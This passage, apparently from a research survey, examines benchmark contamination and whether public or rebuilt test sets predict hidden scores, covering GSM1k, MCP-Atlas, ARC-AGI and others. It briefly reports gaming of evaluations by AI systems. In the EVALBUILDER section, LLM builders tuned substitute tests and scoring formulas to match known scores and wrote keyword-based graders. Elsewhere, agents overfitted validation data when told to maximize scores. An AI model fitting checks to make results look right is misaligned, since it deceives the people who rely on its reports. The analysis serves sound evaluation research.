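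The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model with 60 percent accuracy, chance can produce a gap of up to 3.8 points between tests of this size, so chance alone does not explain the largest gaps. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's lost points at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing. Even the affected models could solve new problems; Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still answered more than half correctly.

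To see whether exposure caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it more probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model tuned for math, had one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the text relatively little probability. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. The researchers suggest that some developers raised their GSM8K scores indirectly, by training on similar problems or by using the test to choose checkpoints.

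The leading models' small gaps could mean that their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or that the models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small gap is poor evidence that a model hasn't seen the test, because memorization can barely raise the score of a model that already solves nearly every problem.

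### Retro-Holdouts: four checks on a rebuilt test

*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard for how closely a rebuilt test must match the original, and also finds gaps in leading models. It rebuilds part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as a "retro-holdout", a held-out set made after the fact. The retro-holdout covers only the Misconceptions category, and only questions that were not filtered for difficulty. The filtering used a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat it.

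The researchers revised their new questions until none of four checks showed a statistically significant difference from the old questions at the 5 percent level.

1. Difficulty: three models that the researchers count as older than TruthfulQA answered both sets. Their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, which was within the margin of error.
2. Machine classification: the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to tell old questions from new ones, and tested it on questions left out of its training. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.
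3. Similarity of meaning: software converted each question and its answer options into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The researchers measured how similar the entries within each set were, then reshuffled the entries between the sets 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. The p-value was 6.7 percent, just above the cutoff.
4. Human judgment: 23 people studied ten labeled examples from each set, then saw groups of two old questions and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 31.3 percent of 230 attempts, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

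The researchers then tested 20 models and found that the public version inflated scores by up to 16 points, including 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. They conclude that direct or indirect exposure to the public questions must have caused the inflation.

That conclusion is too strong, because passing the checks doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard. For one of the older models, the difference in difficulty had a margin of error of 8 points, so a new set several points harder could have passed. Two sets that are equally hard for weak models may also differ for strong ones. Haimes and colleagues illustrate this with an elementary school student who might get the same score on two math exams, one covering every school grade and the other skipping from eighth grade to university. They gave the older models worked examples and extra guesses to reduce this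 problem, but couldn't make those models as capable as GPT-4. Still, exposure probably explains much of a gap as large as 16 points.

It's not clear why leading models had large gaps here but not on GSM1k. One plausible reason is that memory helps strong models more on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic, because they can work out an arithmetic answer they have never seen but not whether a piece of folklore is true.

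The researchers also ran their checks on the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. The BERT classifier distinguished these from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance, and the meaning check also showed a difference. People had barely been able to tell the two sets apart, so a developer that checks its proxy only by eye can miss real differences.

A gap between a model's scores on a public test and on fresh questions is evidence of exposure only if the fresh questions were made by the public test's procedure. Using another kind of question takes much less work, but the gap may then reflect a difference in difficulty. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) automatically turn new research papers into private tests in which a model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. They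 measure overestimation mainly by the difference between a model's public and private scores, divided by the average of the two. A model that scores 80 percent on a public math test and 40 percent on the private one gets 0.67, but it could get the same figure without any exposure if ordering sentences is harder for it than the math test.

### Practice on the type of question

A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on many questions of the same type as those in the test, without showing it any of the actual test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

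The researchers tested 53 base models, meaning models not yet trained to act as assistants. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 17 points higher on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K. The older models gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

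The researchers also created such a lead themselves by training half of the older models on similar questions. Those models then led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave all the models the same training, nearly all of the difference again disappeared.

Another experiment examines whether newer models score higher because they have practiced the test format or because they have seen leaked questions. ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, usually score a model by which answer text it assigns the highest probability. Newer and older models did about equally well under this method. When the researchers put the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If they had memorized the questions, they should have led in both formats. Their advantage seems to come from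 familiarity with lettered multiple-choice questions.

A rebuilt test can't detect this kind of practice, because it has the same type of questions as the original, so practice raises both scores. This does no harm to a developer that only wants to forecast an official score, as long as the official test has the same format as the proxy. But if the proxy has lettered options and the official test asks for free-form answers, practice could raise the proxy score by ten points or more without changing the official score.

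### Test questions in a model's output

Researchers can also find exposure without building a second test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports a search of four base models for leaked questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They checked the output for other questions from the same test that had not been in the input. A question counted as leaked only if its full text, any answer options and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

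The table shows the share of questions leaked in three of the tests: HumanEval (programming), GSM8K and GPQA (graduate-level science). It also shows each model's average score across the suite before and after the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
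| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash produced the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. This is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test. The adjustment also moves ERNIE from first place to last.

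But the adjusted average doesn't estimate ability, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The adjustment lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66 percent, which is surely far below what it could score on new problems. Reciting questions proves that a model has seen them but doesn't show how many points it gained as a result. A rebuilt test does measure a difference in points, though it doesn't prove what caused the difference.

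A clean result in this search doesn't prove much either, because the method misses paraphrased questions and questions a model has seen but doesn't reproduce. ERNIE's leaked share drops to 6.1 percent on HumanEval+, even though it reuses HumanEval's problems, because the reference solution has to match as well.

The same work also tests finished models by repeating an experiment by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 percent of the original tasks and 62.5 percent of the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8 and 68.0 percent. The lower scores could reflect familiarity with the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

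A second experiment, which repeats one by Schaeffer and Räuker, looks for grading rules that the model was never given. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four ranges that the grading software checks. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But an automatic judge found such unstated rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

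### What a zero gap can hide

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that try to stop a model from using memorized answers while it generates text. Researchers usually count such a method as a success if the treated model's average score matches that of a clean model that never saw the questions.

Errors on individual questions can cancel out in the usual measure. Let Δ(q) be the treated model's chance of solving question q minus the clean model's chance. The usual measure averages Δ(q) over all questions and then takes the absolute value. Hou and colleagues take the absolute value for each question first and then average. If the treated model's chances are 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half, the usual measure is zero and theirs is 20 points. They also average within groups of similarly difficult questions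 before combining the groups, because otherwise a method could score well just by making a weak model fail every question. By this measure, earlier methods had removed much less of the effect of exposure than their authors believed.

This measure doesn't work for a rebuilt test because the old and new sets share no questions. Only their average scores can be compared, so the effects of exposure to the old questions and a difference in difficulty can cancel out unnoticed. This may have happened for some models on GSM1k if its problems are slightly easier than GSM8K's.

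### Substitute tests built by language models

Rebuilding a test by hand takes a lot of expert time. In *EVALBUILDER* (October 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had language models do it instead. The original tests were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Five models each had up to 16 hours to build a cheaper substitute for each test, with about 50 new tasks and software to grade them.

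The builders got seven models' scores on the original test and records of how those models had worked through the tasks. They could try their new tasks on these models and revise the tasks as often as they liked. Afterward, the researchers collected fresh answers from the seven models and from three others that the builders had not used. They then counted how many pairs of models the substitute test ranked in the same order as the original. Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

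The results for SWE-bench Verified were poor:

| Builder | Correct pairs, seven known models | Correct pairs involving a held-out model | Rank correlation, all ten | Mean absolute error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 59% | 0.19 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 14% | −0.19 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 32% | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 68% | 0.29 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 68% | 0.59 | 22.2 |

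DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute produced the most accurate scores but ranked the models worse than random guessing would. When models' official scores are close together, a test that scores every model near the group's average will have a small error and still be useless for choosing between them. Claude Opus 4.7's substitute had the best rank correlation, but its scores were 22 points too high on average, and it gave all three held-out models the same score.

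Claude Opus 4.7 did best on Terminal-Bench, with 69 percent of all pairs in the right order. Mean absolute errors on that test ranged from 15 to 34 points. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three held-out models and each builder had only one run on each test. In GPT-5.4's SWE-bench run, one of the held-out models had also answered questions during construction under another model's name.

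Adaptive reuse explains some of the failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked nine tasks from a large pool because the known models' results on them matched their official scores. It then added 31 tasks on which all of these models scored the same, which brought the test to the minimum length without changing the models' order. At that stage, the substitute test ranked 90 percent of the pairs of known models correctly. Its final version ranked 55 percent correctly when the same models gave fresh answers.

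The grading was also weak. GPT-5.4's grading software checked for keywords, signs of code and tests, and answers of a certain length. When Zhu and colleagues submitted keywords, an empty function and some padding, these non-answers got high scores. GPT-5.4 had also adjusted its scoring formula until the average and spread of the known models' scores matched the official ones. This made the substitute look accurate while it was being built, but the average and spread no longer matched on fresh answers.

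Stronger builders may do better, but a developer preparing for a secret test would have less information than these builders, who could study the original tasks and see where seven models had succeeded and failed.

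## Benchmarks and competitions with a public part and a hidden part

Some test owners write a single pool of questions, publish part of it and keep the rest secret. The public part is a convenient proxy for the hidden part because the same people wrote both and the owner can run both with the same harness and grader. Any gap between the two scores must then come from chance, a difference between the two sets of questions, exposure to the public questions, or repeated use of them.

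### MCP-Atlas: 500 public tasks and 500 private ones

*MCP-Atlas*, from the data and testing company Scale AI, measures how well language models use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. Each task gives the model 10 to 25 tools, such as web search, a database or a calculator, and usually takes three to six tool calls. In one task, the model must find the abstract of a paper on advertising and the start date of the user's own most successful ad campaign. A language model checks the answer against a list of facts, and the answer passes if it earns at least 75 percent of the credit. For every task in the public half, Scale has released the list of facts and a worked solution.

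Scale AI reports the pass rates of 20 models on all 1,000 tasks and on the 500 public ones. The other 500 are private, so a model's private score is twice its overall score minus its public score. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Developer | Public | Private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta | 82.4 | 82.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.8 | 77.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 80.6 | 75.8 | 4.8 |
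| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 79.4 | 71.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.4 | 65.8 | 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 64.0 | 64.8 | −0.8 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 48.8 | 40.2 | 8.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 41.2 | 39.2 | 2.0 |

The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's six models, 5.2 for Google's four, 4.8 for Anthropic's six and 3.8 for three open models. Across all 20 models it was 5.6.

Using the public score to predict the private score would have been off by 5.7 points on average, and the prediction would almost always have been too high. Subtracting 5.6 from every public score would have reduced the average error to 2.2 points, though this correction was calculated and tested on the same 20 models. The models ranked almost the same on both parts, with a rank correlation of 0.98. GPT-5.4 fell furthest, from seventh place on the public tasks to tenth on the private ones.

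### Why the public scores were higher

Scale designed the public half to be representative of the whole test, but two halves of a pool are never exactly equally hard. For one model with 65 percent accuracy, chance can produce a gap of up to 5.9 points between two sets of 500 tasks. Averaging over 20 models removes only part of this variation, because they all took the same tasks. If the results of any two models correlate at 0.5 to 0.7 across tasks, a random split would produce an average gap of at least 5.6 points only 1 to 3 percent of the time. So an unlucky split could explain the overall gap, but it isn't a very likely explanation. The way Scale chose the public tasks may also have favored easier ones.

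If the public half is easier, though, every model should score higher on it by a similar amount, with slightly smaller gains in percentage points for models near the top of the scale. A uniform difference in difficulty on the probit scale, large enough to produce the average gap of 5.6 points, would give OpenAI's models a gap of about 5.8 points and Anthropic's about 5.5. The actual averages were 8.4 and 4.8, so the difference between the companies needs another explanation.

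Exposure is one possible explanation for these gaps, since a company's models would gain more if its training data contained the public tasks. Scale AI's announcement of the tasks' release, *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*, is undated, but it lists a score for Claude Opus 4.5, whose version name is dated November 1, 2025. The *MCP-Atlas* leaderboard of December 18 already describes the public tasks as released. Scale measured the gaps when it rescored all the models in April 2026, so the public tasks had been online for at least three months by then.

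However, eight of the 20 models were already on the December leaderboard, so they can hardly have trained on tasks that Scale had published at most a few weeks earlier. The table compares their average gaps with those of the same companies' later models.

| Developer | Models on the December 2025 leaderboard | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.0 (3 models) | 8.8 (3 models) |
| Google | 4.7 (2 models) | 5.7 (2 models) |
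| Anthropic | 4.7 (3 models) | 4.8 (3 models) |
| All three | 6.0 (8 models) | 6.5 (8 models) |

The gaps were about as large for models that were too old to have trained on the public tasks. The clearest case is o3-pro, whose version dates from June 2025, three months before Scale introduced MCP-Atlas. Its gap of 8.6 points is slightly above OpenAI's average. Training on the public tasks may have added a point or two to the gaps of later models, but it can't be the main reason for the gaps.

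Models could still have seen the answers during the test. Many tasks let the model search the web, and by April 2026 the public tasks were online with their answers. Even an older model might have found the solution by searching for the wording of its task. Scale could check for this by looking for the dataset's page in the models' search results.

Another possibility is that the halves contain different mixes of tasks and companies' models are good at different things. Suppose database tasks make up 55 percent of the public half and 45 percent of the private half. If one company's models pass 80 percent of database tasks and 40 percent of all others, they would score 4 points higher on the public half. A company whose models did equally well on both kinds of task would see no gap.

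Chance may contribute too. The gaps for OpenAI's six models are on average 4 points larger than those for the other 14 models. Chance would almost never produce that difference if the six models' results were independent, but models from one company tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If the six behaved like a single model, the difference would be less than two standard errors. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern cautiously because it rests on few models in groups of unequal size, and the models' release dates seem to justify that caution.

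The harness and grader affected some scores more than the choice of half did. In the April rescoring, Scale AI upgraded the grading model, added retries after temporary tool errors and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score rose from 54.1 to 70.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 43.8 to 59.5, while o3-pro's rose only from 43.6 to 44.5. Gemini 3 Pro also overtook GPT-5.2, which went from 60.6 to 67.6. Some models may have used different reasoning settings the second time. A developer that kept the December setup as its proxy would have underestimated scores by up to 16 points, and could have wrongly picked GPT-5.2 over Gemini 3 Pro.

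### GIM: a comparison without exposure

Comparing two parts of a pool when no model has seen either helps show whether a gap is unusual. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) provides such a comparison. The test, made at Meta, has 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. One problem presents a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code on its letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting described in the letter. The model should notice that ZIP codes did not exist until 1963 and infer that the meeting probably never happened.

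The team planned to publish 615 problems and keep 205 private, but all 820 were still private when it tested the models. The leaderboard covers 22 models in 47 configurations, many of which are the same model run with different amounts of reasoning.

Patel and colleagues do not compare percentages. They use an item response theory model:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + ε

Here y is the log-odds of the score on a problem, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p between 0 and 1. The model's ability is θ, and the problem's difficulty is b. The factor a measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, γ is the grader's leniency, and ε is noise. The researchers fitted this formula to all 820 problems, then estimated each configuration's ability twice, once from the public problems and once from the private ones.

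The two estimates correlated at about 0.97. Their median difference was 0.13 logits (the unit of θ), which is about 3 percentage points on a typical problem where the model would otherwise score 50 percent. For about one configuration in twenty, the estimates differed by 0.45 logits or more, or 11 points on such a problem. Training on the public problems can't have caused these differences.

By this standard, MCP-Atlas looks unremarkable, because its public and private scores also correlate at 0.97. The scores differ by 5.6 points on average, but a constant difference between two sets of scores does not affect their correlation.

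GIM's method can't detect a constant difference either, because it estimates each problem's difficulty from the answers of the same models it compares. If the public problems were easier for every model, they would get lower values of b, and the two ability estimates would still match. GIM therefore shows how much individual models vary between the two parts, but not whether a raw percentage on the public part would overestimate the private one.

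Patel and colleagues plan to review any future model whose two ability estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. That rule looks too strict. Their 95 percent intervals for the full test extend about 0.05 logits either way. If each problem provides about the same amount of information, this implies a cutoff of roughly 0.12 logits for the difference between the two parts. The median difference was 0.13, so about half of the configurations would have failed the check even though none had been exposed to the problems. This is partly because the formula counts five graders' scores for the same answer as separate evidence. A cutoff based on the differences among these unexposed configurations, such as 0.45, would raise far fewer false alarms.

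### SWE-Bench Pro: public, held-out and commercial code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), also from Scale AI, has 1,865 programming problems from 41 repositories. Some of the problems would take a professional days. Scale divided them by repository rather than at random. The public set comes from 11 repositories, the held-out set from 12 others, and the commercial set from 18 private repositories belonging to startups. Scale publishes models' results on the commercial set but not its problems.

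If a model scores lower on the commercial set than on the public one, its training data may have included the public problems or the code around them. Another possible explanation is that company code is harder for the model, for instance because it relies on in-house tools that nobody has described on the web.

The held-out set helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a model solves 45 percent of the public problems, 42 percent of the held-out ones and 33 percent of the commercial ones. Neither of the first two sets consists of company code, so the 3-point drop between them is an estimate of what the model gained from the published problems. The further 9-point drop to the commercial set mostly reflects the kind of code. The separation isn't perfect, because a model may have trained on the code of a held-out project, including the fix for a problem, even though Scale never published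 that problem.

Luck also matters more than it would if the problems were independent, because problems from the same repository are related. If a model's pass rate typically varied by 15 points between repositories of similar size, the choice of repositories alone could produce a 12-point gap between the public and held-out sets. A developer building a coding proxy should therefore draw its problems from many projects, with only a few from each.

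### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, offers much more evidence on what happens when people use a public score repeatedly. Entrants receive training data with answers and test data without them. They submit predictions for the whole test set but see their score only on its public part. Kaggle mixes the public and private examples, so entrants should not know which are which. The private scores stay hidden until the competition ends and decide the winners.

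Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For those scored by accuracy, they compared the public and private scores of all submissions, and then of the top 10 percent, which should have adapted most to the public examples. They also tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

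They found little or no sign that repeated use had inflated the public scores. The evidence was less clear for the best submissions, but any inflation was usually smaller than one percentage point.

Public and hidden scores agree far better than theory guarantees. One competition, on predicting voting outcomes, received 35,247 submissions but had only 696 public examples. The worst-case formula for the error from reusing a test set is √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public examples. It gives about 7 here, and since an error in accuracy can't exceed 1, this bound rules out nothing. Yet Roelofs and colleagues do not list this competition among their outliers.

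Most of the outliers had a likely cause other than reuse of a normal test set. In a contest to decode brain recordings, the test data came from seven people and the organizers split it by person, so the public and private scores measured how well a program decoded different people's brains. Another competition had only 400 public and 100 private examples. At 80 percent accuracy, chance can produce a gap of up to 8.8 points between sets that small. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples, chance can produce a gap of at most about half a point.

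Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between data sources may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test. So a large proxy set drawn at random from the official pool can stay accurate after many uses, while one from another source may be inaccurate the first time a developer uses it.

Kaggle also shows that scores can carry over better than ranks. When hundreds of entrants have almost the same public score, tiny random changes can move an entrant many places. In the ImageNet rebuild, where the models ranged from very weak to very strong, ranks carried over better than scores. Whether ranks carry over depends on how far apart the models' scores are and on the quality of the proxy.

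The Kaggle result may not apply to a developer that tests language models. Kaggle limits how many entries a team can submit per day, while a developer can run its own proxy thousands of times. Most entrants in those years also trained their models on data the organizers supplied, whereas a language model's training data may include the test itself, taken from the web. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they have tested can describe the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail.

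### AI agents in Kaggle competitions

AI agents now enter such competitions. MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, gives agents 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent typically sets aside part of the training data as a validation set, tries many solutions and submits the one that scores best on that set. The validation score is the agent's proxy for its official test score.

Choosing the best of many solutions inflates this proxy, as picking the best of many checkpoints does. Suppose an agent tries 50 solutions, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, on 500 validation examples. If the solutions' errors are independent, the winner's validation score will be about 3 points too high on average. If the errors correlate at 0.9, which is more realistic for variations on one program, the average excess is about 1 point.

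An agent can overfit more than Kaggle entrants can because it has the validation data itself, while they see only a score for the public examples. It can fit its solution to particular validation examples, or even train on them. In experiments by Bertran, Roth and Wu, agents with this access often overfitted when told to maximize the score at all costs.

The agent also decides how to split the data, and a poor split can mislead it even if it uses the validation set only once. Suppose a competition's training data has many recordings from each person and its test data comes from new people. If the agent splits the recordings at random, the same people will appear in its training and validation sets. A solution that recognizes individuals will then do well in validation and badly on the test. The agent should instead validate on people whose recordings are all kept out of training.

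Past competitions have a further weakness as tests of agents, because the underlying language model may have memorized the test set. The agent's official score may then be too high as well. This would shrink the gap between validation and test scores, making the agent seem better at predicting its own results than it would be in a new competition.

### Leaks that raise both scores

Comparing public and private scores can't detect a leak that affects both parts equally, because such a leak can raise both scores without creating a gap between them. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, give several examples from its competitions. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organizers processed the files in order of their correct labels, so competitors could work out the answers from the files' timestamps. The organizers also created the artificial signals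 with less numerical precision than the background, which left tiny statistical differences that competitors could use to tell the two apart.

Coding tests have a similar problem, because a repository's history may contain the change that fixed the bug a model has to fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific AI model, reports that its developers changed the official SWE-Bench Pro test environment so that agents could not find the correct solutions in this history. If the hidden problems come with the same kind of history, an agent could look up answers in both parts. Blocking access to the solutions makes the developers' score a better measure of skill, but it may also make it a worse forecast of an official score if the official test still has the flaw.

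Testing a model on another company's servers can also leak the test. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model over the internet. Under this rule, even the hidden questions in ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and the private half of MCP-Atlas count as leaked once they are used to test models that run only on their developers' servers. If a company logged all 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks and trained on them, its next model could improve on both halves without any change in the gap between its public and private scores.

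The methods the authors describe deal with these leaks directly, though the authors have an obvious interest in recommending competitions as the solution. Kaggle can run entrants' models on machines with no network access, so the hidden questions never leave its control. Organizers can also use answers that don't exist yet. CAFA 5, a competition to predict what proteins do, used proteins whose functions no laboratory had determined and scored the entries months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize, a programming competition, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems that people reported during that time.

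A developer can build its own proxy the same way, by collecting problems that appeared after the model finished training. The model can't have trained on them, but it might still find the answers through web search during the test. The new problems may also be easier or harder than the official ones.

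## The ARC-AGI tests: public and hidden scores over three versions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system works out new rules rather than how much it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs three versions and has published scores on both public and hidden tasks for each.

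An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. A rule might fill each closed shape with red. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and a typical task takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

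ARC Prize tests commercial models on semi-private tasks and keeps a fully private set for its prize competition, where entries run offline.

### ARC-AGI-1: a hidden set that turned out harder

When ARC Prize added the semi-private set in 2024, it ran several systems on both sets to check that they were equally hard. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these scores, in percent:

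| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42 | 43 | −1 |
| icecuber | 39 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine many small programs for each task and submitted the most promising ones. The program icecuber won a 2020 competition by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. The other three are ordinary language models given very little prompting.

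The five systems rank in the same order on both sets, but only Claude 3.5 has a gap close to the 7.1-point average. ARC Prize concluded that the public set was probably easier and listed four possible reasons: the sets are small, the models may have seen the public tasks in training, people may have fitted their solutions to the public examples, and nobody had calibrated the difficulty of the sets, of which the public one was made first.

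With 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, chance alone could explain every gap except icecuber's, which is about twice as large as chance would normally produce. Icecuber isn't a language model, so memorized training data can't explain its gap. But its author could have looked at the public tasks while choosing the operations, so overfitting is the most likely cause.

The three language models, by contrast, lost nearly the same amount on the probit scale (0.27, 0.30 and 0.29). OpenAI's o3 is far stronger but lost a similar amount. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 82.8 percent on the public tasks and 75.7 percent on the semi-private ones, a loss of 0.25. We would expect such similar losses if the hidden tasks were simply somewhat harder.

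Greenblatt's system doesn't fit this pattern. A loss of 0.29 would have taken it from 42 percent to about 31, but it scored 43. It was built on GPT-4o, so whatever raised GPT-4o's own public score apparently didn't raise the system's. Luck may account for part of the difference, but 12 points is a large difference to get by chance, even on only 100 tasks.

Whether the hidden tasks are harder by design or by chance matters little for forecasting, because the next model will be tested on the same 100 tasks, and they will be just as hard for it.

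### ARC-AGI-2: sets matched with human testers

ARC Prize measured the difficulty of the second version's tasks by having more than 400 untrained people try them. Each person attempted 33 test grids on average, out of an initial pool of 1,848. ARC Prize ended up with three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each (public, semi-private and fully private). According to eWeek, it calibrated the sets to be independent and identically distributed, as if all three had been drawn at random from one pool, so that scores on them are directly comparable.

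These numbers work out to about seven attempts per grid, which is too few to measure the difficulty of a single grid accurately. If half of all people can solve a grid, the share among seven testers will typically be off by 19 points. Comparisons between whole sets are more reliable because they use many more attempts. The public set has 172 test grids, and 1,200 attempts on them would give an average solve rate accurate to about 1.4 points, or somewhat worse because each person contributed many attempts.

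The new ImageNet images were too hard because the researchers matched noisy ratings across different sources. ARC-AGI-2 avoids this problem as long as all three sets come from the same pool, because luck then affects them equally. Still, sets that are equally hard for people may differ in difficulty for a language model.

One solver's results suggest that the match is good for models too. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1 percent on the public tasks and an official 72.9 percent on the semi-private ones. Land suggests three reasons for the 3.2-point gap. Some loss on unseen tasks is natural. OpenAI's servers were unreliable during the official run, which caused many failures and retries. ARC Prize also requires companies not to retain its hidden tasks, and OpenAI's no-retention mode switches off tool use. Protecting the hidden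 tasks therefore changed the harness, and a developer that tests with tools in-house can expect a lower official score for that reason alone.

Entries in the prize competition must also finish all 240 hidden tasks within 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, can generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid in that time, enough for one long attempt but not for the second that the rules allow. A proxy run without this limit would overestimate the hidden score.

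A small gap between matched sets does not rule out training aimed at the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the third version, explains how a developer could do this. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, software checks the answers, and the developer trains on the correct reasoning. This cycle repeats, possibly with millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a task as bare numbers, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors.

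That shows familiarity with the format, but not how many points the familiarity added. Like practice on lettered multiple-choice questions, it would raise public and hidden scores together, so forecasts of the hidden scores would be no less accurate. The foundation still objects because it wants to measure how models handle something new.

### ARC-AGI-3: hidden games unlike the public ones

The foundation therefore made the hidden part of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public part. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and has to find out what they do and what counts as winning. Every game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

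ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the number of moves a typical human player makes by the number the model makes, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the total score is the average over all games.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated April 2026, describes the public games as "materially easier" and the private ones as intentionally outside the public games' distribution, with limited overlap in how they work. This keeps developers from preparing for the private games by practicing on the public ones, but it also makes public scores a poor proxy for private scores.

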